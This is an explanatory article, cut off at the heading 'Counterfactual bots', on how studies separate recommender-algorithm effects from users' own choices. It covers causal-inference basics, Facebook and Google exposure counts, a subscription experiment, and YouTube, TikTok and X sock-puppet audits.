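# How studies separate algorithmic influence from users' own choices

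## Why influence and choice are hard to tell apart

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender system, is software that selects which posts, videos or products a person sees and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, X and TikTok all use them. Critics have argued for years that these systems lead people toward extreme or one-sided political material, while others reply that viewers of such material went looking for it. Both accounts could explain why heavy viewers of partisan content tend to hold partisan views.

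Researchers try to separate algorithmic influence from self-selection. Algorithmic influence is the difference an algorithm makes to what a person sees, does or believes, compared with a stated alternative. Self-selection occurs when people end up with different content because of tastes and beliefs they already had.

Influence and choice were hard to tell apart even before feeds existed. Researchers who studied newspapers and radio in the mid-twentieth century worried about selective exposure, the habit of choosing coverage that agrees with one's opinions, because readers of a partisan paper may have been partisans before they bought it. Unlike a newspaper, which printed the same front page for everyone, a feed changes with the reader. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the computational research, therefore treats selective exposure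 on current platforms as a joint product of user choice and feed design.

### The feedback loop

Meta's public description of its ranking, *Facebook Feed AI system*, lists four steps. The system first gathers posts that a user's friends, groups and followed Pages have shared. It then reads signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how the user has interacted with that person before, and a lightweight model narrows the posts to about 500. Other models predict how the user will respond to the remaining posts. Finally, the system sorts those posts by a score based on the predictions.

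Many of the signals record what the user has done, such as how often they scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the last seven days, or how many videos they watched for more than 30 seconds in the last fourteen. Meta reports using over 100 prediction models, including ones that estimate how likely the user is to comment, share or linger, and it also surveys users about whether a post was worth their time. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code that X released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement.

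Engagement here means what a person clicks, watches, likes or shares, and exposure means what appears on the person's screen. Today's engagement shapes tomorrow's exposure, and tomorrow's exposure sets the options for the next round of engagement. Two relations describe the loop:

exposure today = f(preference today, algorithm today)

preference tomorrow = g(preference today, exposure today)

Users' preferences affect recommendations only indirectly, because the software has only clicks, viewing times and the occasional survey answer to go on. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the feedback loop between users and the recommender in more detail. In this model, a user's next interest in an item may depend on their current interest, the items displayed and their clicks, while the same clicks update the recommender.

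*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) presents a simple model in which a user holds an opinion between −1 and +1 on a single issue and a news aggregator offers articles that are either for (+1) or against (−1). After each headline, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the current opinion and the article's position. The chance of a click is one half plus half the product of opinion and position, so a user at +0.2 clicks on 60 percent of the articles for and 40 percent of those against. The aggregator mostly shows whichever side has drawn the higher share of clicks so far, and occasionally shows the other.

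Suppose the weights, invented for this example, are 0.1 on the original opinion, 0.8 on the current one and 0.1 on the article. If the aggregator settles on showing only favourable articles, the user who began at +0.2 moves to +0.28 after one article and very near +0.6 after twenty, and by then clicks on 80 percent of what appears. A second user has held an opinion of +0.6 all along, and articles do not change it. This user also clicks on 80 percent, and the aggregator again shows favourable articles. A researcher who starts recording at that point collects matching clicks from both users, even though the feed tripled the strength of the first user's opinion and had no effect on the second's.

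Records from the start would help in this toy case, since the first user's click rate rises from 60 to 80 percent. But elections, friends and events also change real people's opinions, so a rise in a real user's click rate would be ambiguous too.

Extreme tastes after long use of a platform don't show whether the algorithm caused them. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the item is shown but ignored. Under that assumption, tastes become extreme even when the system picks items at random, though more slowly than when it predicts well. They conclude that how a user's interests respond to what they see determines whether this drift happens, while the recommender can speed it up or slow it down. They proved this for an assumed model of user psychology and checked it on synthetic data, not on people.

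The feedback loop can also run while users' preferences stay fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a system with two items to recommend. If its training data already lean toward one item, the system recommends that item, which tilts the next batch of data further. This makes it hard to infer users' real tastes from a platform's logs because, as *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out, an earlier recommender has usually shaped the data on which the current one trains.

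### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Statisticians define an algorithm's effect by imagining two outcomes for every person. Y(1) is what someone would believe after a year with an algorithmic feed, in which a ranking system picks and orders the posts. Y(0) is what the same person would believe after a year with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Each person lives through only one of the two years, so nobody can observe the other outcome, called the counterfactual, or the effect itself.

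Averages over groups get further. Suppose some people use the algorithmic feed by choice (call them the exposed) and others use the chronological one. A researcher can measure the average of Y(1) among the exposed and the average of Y(0) among the unexposed, and subtract. Now add and subtract one more quantity, the average of Y(0) among the exposed, and regroup:

observed gap = [average Y(1) among the exposed − average Y(0) among the exposed] + [average Y(0) among the exposed − average Y(0) among the unexposed]

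The left bracket is the effect of the algorithm on the people who used it. The right bracket is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if everyone had used the chronological feed. The identity follows from algebra and holds for any data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives it in an equivalent form. The two brackets are hard to separate because both contain the average of Y(0) among the exposed, which is a counterfactual.

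In a hypothetical example, a thousand people choose to use the algorithmic feed and a thousand use the chronological feed. After a year, all of them answer a survey question about whether they believe a disputed claim about crime.

| Share who believe the claim (invented) | People who chose the algorithmic feed | People who chose the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| After a year of the algorithmic feed | 60% (observed) | 45% (counterfactual) |
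| After a year of the chronological feed | 55% (counterfactual) | 40% (observed) |

The survey finds that 60 percent of people who chose the algorithmic feed believe the claim, compared with 40 percent of those who did not. Without the algorithm, 55 percent of the first group would still have believed it, so 15 points of the 20-point gap come from selection and 5 from the algorithm. But the survey measures only the 60 and 40 percent, and it would find the same figures if the 55 were a different number. If it were 40, the whole gap would be algorithmic influence. If it were 65, the algorithm would have made its users 5 points less likely to believe the claim, and selection would account for 25 points in the other direction.

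Researchers usually address this problem by comparing users of the same age, education and party. This works if they have measured everything that affects both the choice of feed and the belief, an assumption that *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls "fundamentally untestable". A taste for alarming crime stories, for example, would affect both, but surveys rarely measure it. The feedback loop also makes it harder to decide which variables to control for. *Unconfoundedness*, a textbook chapter on such adjustments, warns against controlling for variables that might themselves be outcomes of the treatment. After some years on a platform, a user's declared interests, followed accounts and even party loyalty might be such outcomes.

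Random assignment removes the problem. If researchers assign feeds by lottery, the average of Y(0) is the same in both groups apart from chance, and the right bracket drops to zero. Suppose researchers pool the 2,000 people in the example and give each feed to a random half. About 52.5 percent of the algorithmic group and about 47.5 percent of the chronological group will believe the claim, and the 5-point difference is now the effect. The lottery balances traits that nobody thought to measure as well as those on the questionnaire. The lottery removes the bias, not the statistical analysis that follows, so the same regression on people who picked their own feeds would still be biased.

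### What is shown, what is consumed, what is believed

Arguments about algorithms tend to conflate whether an algorithm changes what people are shown, what they consume, and what they believe. An algorithm can affect some of these and not others. A new ranking might double the number of partisan posts on a screen while the user scrolls past every one. Someone might watch many more partisan videos and keep the same opinions. Beliefs might even shift without any engagement, as in the model of Rossi and colleagues, where the headline alone changes opinions and clicks only give the aggregator data.

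The data researchers have limit which questions they can answer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that panels of real users' browsing record what people clicked on but not what the platform offered them. Audits, which record what a system serves to chosen inputs, capture the offers but usually lack a comparison with what users would have watched without them. Suppose a user who follows every recommendation ends up with a heavily partisan diet. If an otherwise identical user who ignored all recommendations would have watched equally partisan material, the recommender did not cause the bias, even if the recommended videos look alarming.

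So each of the questions needs a named alternative, and the literature uses several.

Studies most often use a chronological feed as the comparison, but it is less neutral than it sounds. When a Facebook user picks the newest-first option, Meta also leaves out recommended content, so the switch changes both which posts can appear and their order. The user may also have followed some accounts because of earlier recommendations. Researchers call this carry-over, an effect of past exposure that lasts after the algorithm is turned off.

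A study can also compare a ranking with a different one, such as one that moves hostile posts further down. This isolates the effect of a single design decision but does not measure the overall effect of ranking. Results for one ranking may not hold for another. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated an online shop and found that repeated retraining concentrated purchases on a small set of items under most of the recommenders, but only some of them made shoppers more alike.

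The broadest comparison is between using a platform and not using it at all. Quitting removes the algorithm along with news from friends, advertisements and the time spent scrolling. The measured effect depends on what people do instead, since replacing Facebook with cable news is a different change from replacing it with gardening.

Two careful studies can report opposite results and both be right, because they may have different estimands. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it estimates, including which effect of which change, compared with what, and for which people. Most experiments change the feed for some users and leave everyone else's alone. Changing it for the whole platform might lead publishers and politicians to write different posts, so the population-wide effect can differ from the effect of changing one person's feed.

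### Reading an experiment's numbers

Participants do not always do what researchers assign them to do. In a deactivation study, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stay off a platform for some weeks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of the paid group stay off, while 5 percent of the comparison group quit on their own. At the end, the paid group scores 3 points lower on a 100-point scale of political hostility.

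Those 3 points are the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. This estimate relies only on the random assignment, but it is diluted because a fifth of the paid group never left. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that comparing the people who left with those who stayed does not solve this problem, because the researchers randomized the offer and not the leaving. People who keep to such a bargain probably cared less about the platform in the first place, so the comparison reintroduces selection bias.

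The accepted correction is to divide the effect of assignment by the share of people whose behaviour it changed. Here that share is 80 − 5 = 75 percent, so if assignment worked only through those people, the average effect on them is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 points. This is called the local average treatment effect. Calculating it this way requires two assumptions beyond random assignment. The first is that nobody does the reverse of their assignment, quitting only if unpaid, which is easy to believe. The second is that assignment affects the outcome only through leaving the platform. This is harder to believe, because a payment for quitting Facebook might make people think about politics and Facebook whether they quit or not.

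The 4-point figure also applies only to people who left because of the payment. It does not cover users who would not leave for the amount offered, and those may be the users who worry critics most. The larger figure is also no more certain than the smaller one, because the division increases the margin of error by the same factor.

To compare results across different scales, researchers express them in standard deviation (SD) units, which measure a change relative to how much people typically differ on the outcome. If ratings of the opposing party on a 100-point warmth scale have a standard deviation of 20, a 2-point change is 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that change would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The same unit can be used for a seven-point agreement question in a trial of persuasion by chatbots. However, the size of an effect in SD units depends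 on how much people in the sample differ. In a group with more similar ratings and a standard deviation of 10, the same 2-point change is 0.2 SD.

Many experiments in this field report no statistically significant effect, which can mean either that any effect is very small or that the study was too imprecise to tell. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. In a simple comparison of two groups of 100 people each, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, extends about 0.28 standard deviations (SD) either side of the estimate. With 20,000 people in each group, it extends about 0.02 SD. If both studies estimate an effect of exactly zero, the larger one has a precise null result because it excludes any effect bigger than about 0.02 SD. The smaller one is inconclusive because its data are also compatible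 with a sizeable shift toward or away from extremity.

For null results such as those from Meta's 2020 election experiments, the width of the confidence interval matters as much as the estimate. Even a precise null result applies only to the effect the experiment measured. If switching to a chronological feed for three months changes opinions by no more than 0.02 SD on average, that rules out a large average effect of the switch on those people in those months. It doesn't show how much ten years of algorithmic ranking had already changed those people's opinions.

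## Counting what is shown and what is clicked on Facebook and Google

Browsing panels don't record what a platform showed its users, but the platform's own logs record both what was shown and what was clicked. Researchers with access to those logs can compare the mix of political news at each step and see where it narrows. In the best-known study of this kind, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (*Science*, 2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, working at Facebook, counted how much news from the other political side users' friends shared, how much of it the feed showed, and how much of it users clicked.

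Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million active US Facebook users who stated a political affiliation in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They used a text classifier to separate hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport and entertainment, and kept the 226,000 hard-news links shared by at least 20 users with a stated affiliation. They scored each story from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by averaging the affiliations of the people who shared it. Links to FoxNews.com averaged +0.80 and links to HuffingtonPost.com −0.65. A story is cross-cutting for a user if it circulates mainly among people of the opposite affiliation. Because the score is based on who shares a story, it reflects differences of topic as well as slant.

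Friends of these users shared hard news about 3.8 billion times. The links appeared on users' screens 903 million times, just under a quarter as often, and users clicked them 59 million times. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, the company's accompanying blog post (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), gives the cross-cutting share at each stage.

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
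|---|---|---|
| What random users share | 45% | 40% |
| What the user's friends share | 23% | 34% |
| What appears in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| What the user clicks | 20% | 29% |

(The *Science* article puts the friends' row one point higher, at 24 and 35 percent.)

Bakshy and colleagues also expressed the last two steps as risk ratios. Liberals were 8 percent less likely to see a cross-cutting story that a friend had shared than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 5 percent less likely. Among the stories they saw, liberals were 6 percent less likely to click a cross-cutting one than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17 percent less likely. These are relative reductions, not percentage points. Suppose a liberal's friends share 100 stories, 24 of them cross-cutting, and the feed shows 25 percent of the 76 agreeable ones, or 19. An 8 percent reduction means the feed shows 23 percent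 of the cross-cutting stories, or about 5.5, so the cross-cutting share falls from 24 percent of stories shared to 22.5 percent of stories shown. An editorial summary that *Science* ran with the article gives much larger losses, roughly 15 percent from ranking and 70 percent from clicking, neither of which matches the article's figures.

The team concluded that friend networks limited the mix of content most and that, among the users they studied, individual choices limited it more than algorithms did. The table supports the first conclusion, at least for liberals, whose cross-cutting share halves at the friend-network step. The second is less well supported, because although conservatives lost far more cross-cutting content at the click than at the ranking, liberals lost slightly more at the ranking. For liberals, then, individual choices limited the mix more than the algorithm did only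 if those choices include the choice of friends.

### Why the stages do not isolate choice

Critics replied within days. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig objected to comparing the effects of ranking and choice, because they happen in sequence and users can choose only from what the feed shows them. He likened the comparison to asking whether smoking or coal mining is more dangerous by studying coal miners who smoke. The post also includes a sentence from the study's early online version, in which the Facebook team said they "conclusively establish" that choices matter more. The printed version drops those words and limits the claim to the population under study.

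Clicks and ranking also affect each other. Bakshy and colleagues say the factors that order the feed include how often a user has clicked on links to particular websites, so some of the 8 and 5 percent losses may reflect earlier clicks. An algorithm that withholds stories because of past clicks still makes a difference compared with one that ignores clicks, but the logs contain no feed ranked without clicks. What appears on the screen also depends on how often people log in and how far they scroll, so the ranking step does not reflect the algorithm alone.

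Neither the ranking figure nor the click figure in Bakshy and colleagues' study includes the clicks a story loses because the feed places it lower. The researchers counted a story as seen if its link appeared on the screen at all, whether in second place or fortieth, and they adjusted the click comparison for position. If the feed moves a cross-cutting story well down the page and the user scrolls past it, the ranking figure doesn't change because the user still saw the story, and the adjustment removes the effect of the move from the click figure. The adjustment makes sense for measuring choice, but lower placement does reduce clicks. By Sandvig's reading of the supplementary material, a link at the top of the feed is 10 to 15 percent more likely to be clicked than the same link in fortieth place.

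Users choose their friends, mostly through school, family and work, and Facebook suggests people they may know. Friend selection, the step that narrows the mix most for liberals, therefore reflects both offline social life and another recommendation algorithm. Eight years later, Messing conceded that the claim about individual choices had ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations.

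The sample included only adults who logged in at least four days a week, had interacted with a hard-news link, and had declared a political affiliation that the researchers could interpret. Sandvig calculated that only about 4 percent of Facebook users declare such an affiliation. People who announce their politics probably treat political news differently from other users, so this selection could affect the result. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, complained that readers could find the selection procedure only in the supplement. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in the magazine Noema, added that the losses from ranking and from clicking were fairly similar in size, a point missing from the headlines that blamed users.

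In Quartz's *Facebook’s “proof” that it’s not a political echo chamber*, Bakshy accepted the limitation and said the team had taken everyone for whom it could answer the question. A longer defence by the team, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), argues that worries about echo chambers mostly concern people who declare their politics and regularly see political news. The team calculated that the 10.1 million users were 25 percent of the site's active US adults, a smaller group than the one Sandvig used to get 4 percent. Another reason for relying on declarations was that guessing people's politics from their clicks or friendships would have selected the sample on the behaviour the study set out to measure. The team added that, in a preliminary analysis, users with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so the levels in the table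 probably do not carry over to less partisan users.

Their best evidence for the role of choice concerns people whose friends had shared at least one story from each side. Of these, 96 percent saw at least one cross-cutting story in the feed, but only 54 percent clicked on one, while 87 percent clicked on an agreeable story. This is evidence against the idea that the feed cuts people off from opposing views. But the 96 percent includes anyone who saw even one such story in six months, so the feed could still have filtered out many others.

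The team claimed less about causes than the headlines did. The same defence lists questions that need experiments or something close to them, including how far people pick a story *because* it is cross-cutting and how changes to ranking alter selective exposure.

### The same count on 208 million users

A later study, published in *Science* in 2023 by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, dealt with the sampling problem by counting nearly everybody. It was part of a project that Meta and outside academics ran together around the 2020 US election, in which most of the studies were experiments. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), it covered 208 million active US adults, each with an ideology score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted anyone at 0.35 or below as liberal and anyone at 0.65 or above as conservative. They followed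 political news links from September 2020 to the start of February 2021, keeping about 640,000 links shared more than 100 times, from 35,000 websites.

For each link they recorded a potential audience (everyone who could have seen it), an exposed audience (everyone whose feed showed it) and an engaged audience (everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared). They measured how politically mixed each story's audience was, whereas the 2015 study measured how varied each user's news was. Their segregation index is the conservative share of the audience for the average item that conservatives saw, minus the conservative share of the audience for the average item that liberals saw. It would be 0 if both sides saw the same items and 1 if they saw no items in common.

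Measured by website, the segregation index for exposed audiences was around 0.35. The index would be 0.35 if, for example, the average item seen by conservatives had an audience that was 70 percent conservative and the average item seen by liberals had an audience that was 35 percent conservative. Segregation rose from potential to exposed to engaged audiences, and the researchers attributed the increase to both algorithmic and social amplification. Posts from Pages and Groups, which users join by interest, were more segregated than posts from friends.

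Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, disputed the part about ranking, and *Science* later published the argument as a letter. Messing had left Facebook in 2020 but had an obvious interest as a co-author of the 2015 article. But the objection rests on González-Bailón and colleagues' own results. When they also computed the index for individual stories, it did not rise between potential and exposed audiences.

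The index can rise when measured by site even though it stays the same when measured by story. In an invented example, conservatives and liberals each have 20 political links available, ten from a video site that hosts everything and ten from their own side's partisan outlet, and the two sides never share the same link. Measured by story, every audience is one-sided and the index is 1. Measured by site, the video site's audience is evenly mixed, so a conservative's average link comes from a site whose audience is 75 percent conservative. For a liberal the figure is 25 percent, so the index is 0.5. If the feed then drops half the video links because they load slowly, the averages move to about 83 and 17 percent and the index by site rises to 0.67, although the stories are no more one-sided than before.

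Messing is right that the story-level figures are the better guide, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting by website understates segregation. Segregation is also far higher overall when measured by story. On this evidence, Facebook's political news was heavily divided, and most of the division already existed in the pool of stories each side could have seen.

That still does not rule out an influence from Facebook's algorithms. Division rises slightly after ranking for links from friends and Pages but falls for links from Groups, so the average stays flat. Facebook also recommends friends, Pages and Groups, and González-Bailón and colleagues note in their supplement that the pool results from earlier curation, some of it algorithmic. A count that starts from the pool cannot measure how much of the division those earlier recommendations caused.

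### Search results and the sites people visit

Google Search has no friend network to account for, and users begin by typing a query. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) studied search results and clicks without Google's help. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they surveyed volunteers who installed a browser extension that saved each page of Google results as it appeared. They compared those results with the links participants followed from them, counted as sites visited within a minute of the search, and with all the news sites participants visited.

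Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. The preprint *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat at each stage.

| Partisan gap in average news score | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
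| Results that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that participants followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that participants visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The last figure in the table is about as large as the difference between Fox News (0.608) and Breitbart (0.742). The samples were small. The preprint has search results from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, and Northeastern University gives 275 and 418 for the published version.

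Some of the small gap in what Google showed came from what people typed. In 2020, strong Republicans saw results slightly further right than independents did, but the difference was no longer significant after Robertson and colleagues adjusted for the wording of queries. After the same adjustment, strong Republicans still followed links to sources 0.06 to 0.09 points further right than independents did, while strong Democrats showed no comparable tilt.

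News from unreliable sites was rare throughout. In 2018, about 2 percent of result pages contained any, and 12 percent of participants made 90 percent of the visits to these sites.

This is stronger evidence for choice than the Facebook count, because participants on both sides saw much the same results and then chose different ones. But the comparison covers only differences between partisans. If Google steered everyone toward the same outlets, the partisan gap in results would be zero, however much that steering affected what people read. The bottom row of the table doesn't measure choice alone, because it includes visits that came through other platforms' recommenders, such as a visit to Breitbart from a Facebook post. The site-level scores also have the weakness that Messing identified. Two people whose results lead to the same newspaper may be looking at columns with opposite politics.

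### Randomly offered subscriptions

All of these studies observed a system running as usual. They can show whether the range of content narrows among users' friends, in the ranking, or in what users click. Reformers need this information to decide which step deserves attention. The studies do not show what the same people would have seen under a different system, and none tested whether anyone's opinions changed.

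*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports a field experiment and was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021. Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets, whose posts could then appear in their feeds. Levy tracked the subscriptions, the news that participants saw on Facebook, the news sites they visited, the posts they shared and their political attitudes.

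The offers were random, so Levy could attribute later differences in reading to them. The random variation in what people saw on Facebook substantially changed the slant of the news sites they visited. This complicates the earlier counts, which attributed clicks to the user. If new posts can change what people read, the reading habits in a platform's logs partly reflect the posts people were shown in the past.

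The design also isolates the effect of ranking better than ordinary logs, in which a liberal outlet may be missing from a conservative's feed simply because the user never followed it. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show users posts from outlets on the opposing side even when they had subscribed to those outlets. Seeing news from the other side made people less negative toward the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed political opinions.

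Comparing subscribers reintroduces selection bias, however, because a conservative who accepts an offer to follow a liberal newspaper is probably not a typical conservative. Subscribers' behavior could also affect the size of the shortfall. If new subscribers scrolled past the first few posts from the opposing outlet, a system trained on engagement would have shown them fewer of the outlet's later posts.

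## Scripted accounts on YouTube

Levy's new subscribers may have trained their own feeds by scrolling past posts from the opposing outlet. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by replacing the user with a sock puppet, an account run by a script that imitates a user, and recording what the platform serves it. They can do this without the platform's help.

Researchers usually run a sock-puppet audit of YouTube in two phases, using accounts or browser profiles that they set up with no history. In the training phase, each account plays a list of videos, such as a hundred clips from conservative commentators, so that YouTube personalizes its recommendations. In the testing phase, a script follows a fixed rule, such as always playing the video that YouTube lines up next, and saves the recommendations that appear. The researchers then score the saved videos for political slant and compare the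 accounts.

Researchers decide what each scripted account watches, so no users select themselves into the conservative group. Any systematic difference in what YouTube offers two groups of accounts is therefore an effect of their viewing histories. These audits vary the viewing history while keeping the algorithm the same, so they don't measure algorithmic influence, which would require varying the algorithm for the same person.

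### What YouTube offered 100,000 accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. They scored each video's slant by looking at the Twitter users who had shared it and counting how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those users followed:

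slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 30 of the right-wing accounts and 10 of the left-wing ones scores +0.5. Haroon and colleagues split the scale into very left (below −0.6), left, center, right and very right (+0.6 and above). Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 random videos from a single category. The script then saved the homepage and, starting from a random video, repeatedly followed the up-next recommendation, as YouTube's autoplay does.

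Homepage recommendations mostly matched the accounts' training. The first recommendation was very left for 58 percent of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. Those shares fell to 33.6 and 48 percent across the first eight recommendations, roughly what a visitor sees without scrolling. About 16 percent of the very-left accounts' first recommendations leaned right, and about 8 percent of the very-right accounts' leaned left.

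Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline. Very-right accounts received a very-right video as their first recommendation 65.5 percent of the time, which is high compared with 24 percent for center accounts. But the very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, so their recommendations were milder than their viewing history.

Following the up-next trail barely changed how extreme the videos were. From the start of the trail to its twentieth step, the average slant of matching videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right ones. With this many accounts, even shifts this small are statistically significant. However, very-right accounts got 37 percent more very-right recommendations at step twenty than at the start, while very-left recommendations to very-left accounts stayed roughly flat.

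Haroon and colleagues also checked the trail against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled politically problematic, in categories ranging from "QAnon" and "Alt-right" to "Socialist". The share of recommendations leading to these channels rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, and 36 percent of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. Small shares per step add up over a long trail. If each of 20 steps carried an independent 2 percent chance, about a third of accounts would encounter at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

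Haroon and colleagues also see signs of a right-wing bias in the algorithm. For center accounts, 44 percent of first recommendations leaned right and only 30 percent were center. A small set of accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video also received a heavily right-leaning homepage. But YouTube may hold more right-leaning videos on these topics, and the audit can't separate the supply of videos from the way the algorithm ranks them. By contrast, a team at New York University Abu Dhabi published a 2023 audit in which YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, according to its later paper *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that current audits have weaknesses including low reproducibility and findings that don't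 stay valid for long.

### The same method on TikTok

The Abu Dhabi team then studied TikTok in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). They considered TikTok a good place to look for effects of the algorithm itself because its For You feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones and faked the phones' locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts were trained for a day on up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, then spent six days watching whatever the feed served. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the training as a neutral comparison. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable, and they yielded more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos by majority vote, using English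 transcripts, which existed for 23 percent of the distinct videos.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more material favoring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more material from the other side, mostly attacks. Anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic accounts at a rate of 14.2 percent, while anti-Republican videos reached Republican accounts at 5.8 percent. The team built 48 models in which TikTok's recommendations depended only on visible engagement, such as likes, comments and follower counts. The observed skew was substantially larger than these models predicted.

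Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause of the skew, which might be TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else. They also point to an imbalance in their training material. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, whereas the Republican set leaned toward independent creators, so TikTok may have been responding to a taste for politicians as well as for Democrats. The researchers argue that users' choices are unlikely to explain the whole skew. This is trivially true of the bots, which made no choices, but the argument is weaker for people, who can swipe a video away after a second and whose activity shapes the next recommendations.

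How researchers train the accounts also affects what they find. In the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched a large number of partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations did not become meaningfully political. The researchers then changed the training procedure. If they had stopped at the pilot, they could have concluded that TikTok doesn't sort users by politics, when the training may have been too weak to affect recommendations.

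### The amplification paradox

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts always followed the up-next recommendation, so the audit describes what would happen to users who did the same. Real viewers see a page of options and ignore most of them. A bot that accepts every recommendation therefore measures what YouTube recommends without measuring how people choose among the options.

Audits have found that following recommendations leads toward partisan or conspiratorial videos, but studies of real browsing find that people mostly reach such videos by other routes. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings could be true of the same system.

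Their simulated platform has 600 users and 600 items in five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. Each user assigns each item a value, called utility. Center items appeal to many users and extreme items to few. The recommender uses collaborative filtering. It finds the ten users whose past consumption is most similar to a given user's and suggests items they consumed, 20 at a time. During a warm-up period, users choose according to their tastes, which gives the recommender data. The simulation then runs in two ways.

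In one version, a new user consumes one starting item and then picks at random from the recommendations, much like a sock puppet. Extreme items become more common in the recommendations wherever the user starts. For a user who starts with a Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rises from about 13 percent at the first step to about 17 percent at the twentieth, compared with 12.5 percent of the catalogue.

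In the other version, users choose in proportion to utility, so they are twice as likely to pick an item they value twice as much. In an invented example where three of the 20 items on offer are Far Right, a bot picking at random takes one of the three 15 percent of the time. A centrist who values each of them a twentieth as much as each other item takes one less than 1 percent of the time, and an enthusiast who values them ten times as much takes one 64 percent of the time. When users chose this way, the system hardly ever recommended extreme items to people who started in the center. A recommender that learns from refusals stops recommending the items a user refuses, but a sock puppet that never refuses gives it no refusals to learn from.

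Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define a topic as amplified for a user if the user consumes more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. By that measure, the simulated system de-amplified extreme content on average. But without a recommender, people would find YouTube videos through search, subscriptions and links from elsewhere, not by choosing from the whole catalogue, and they might find a larger or smaller amount of extreme content that way.

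The simulation uses one set of parameters and assumes that tastes never change, so it can't represent a recommender that gradually makes someone more extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues liken it to an "existence proof". It shows that the two findings can both be true, so an alarming audit isn't enough to conclude that what users watch is alarming. It does not show that YouTube works this way.

Researchers can also use a language model to give scripted accounts preferences. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model played one of 14 personas on each account, built from census data and a survey-based typology of American political groups, and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.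 Accounts with the same persona gave X different ages, genders or locations, so the team could measure how X responded to those details while behavior stayed the same. They argue that any bias in the language model cancels out in such comparisons. The bias still matters for estimating what real conservatives or progressives see, because the estimate depends on whether the model chooses as they would. Tests of chatbots that use simulated users have the same problem.

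### Counterfactual bots

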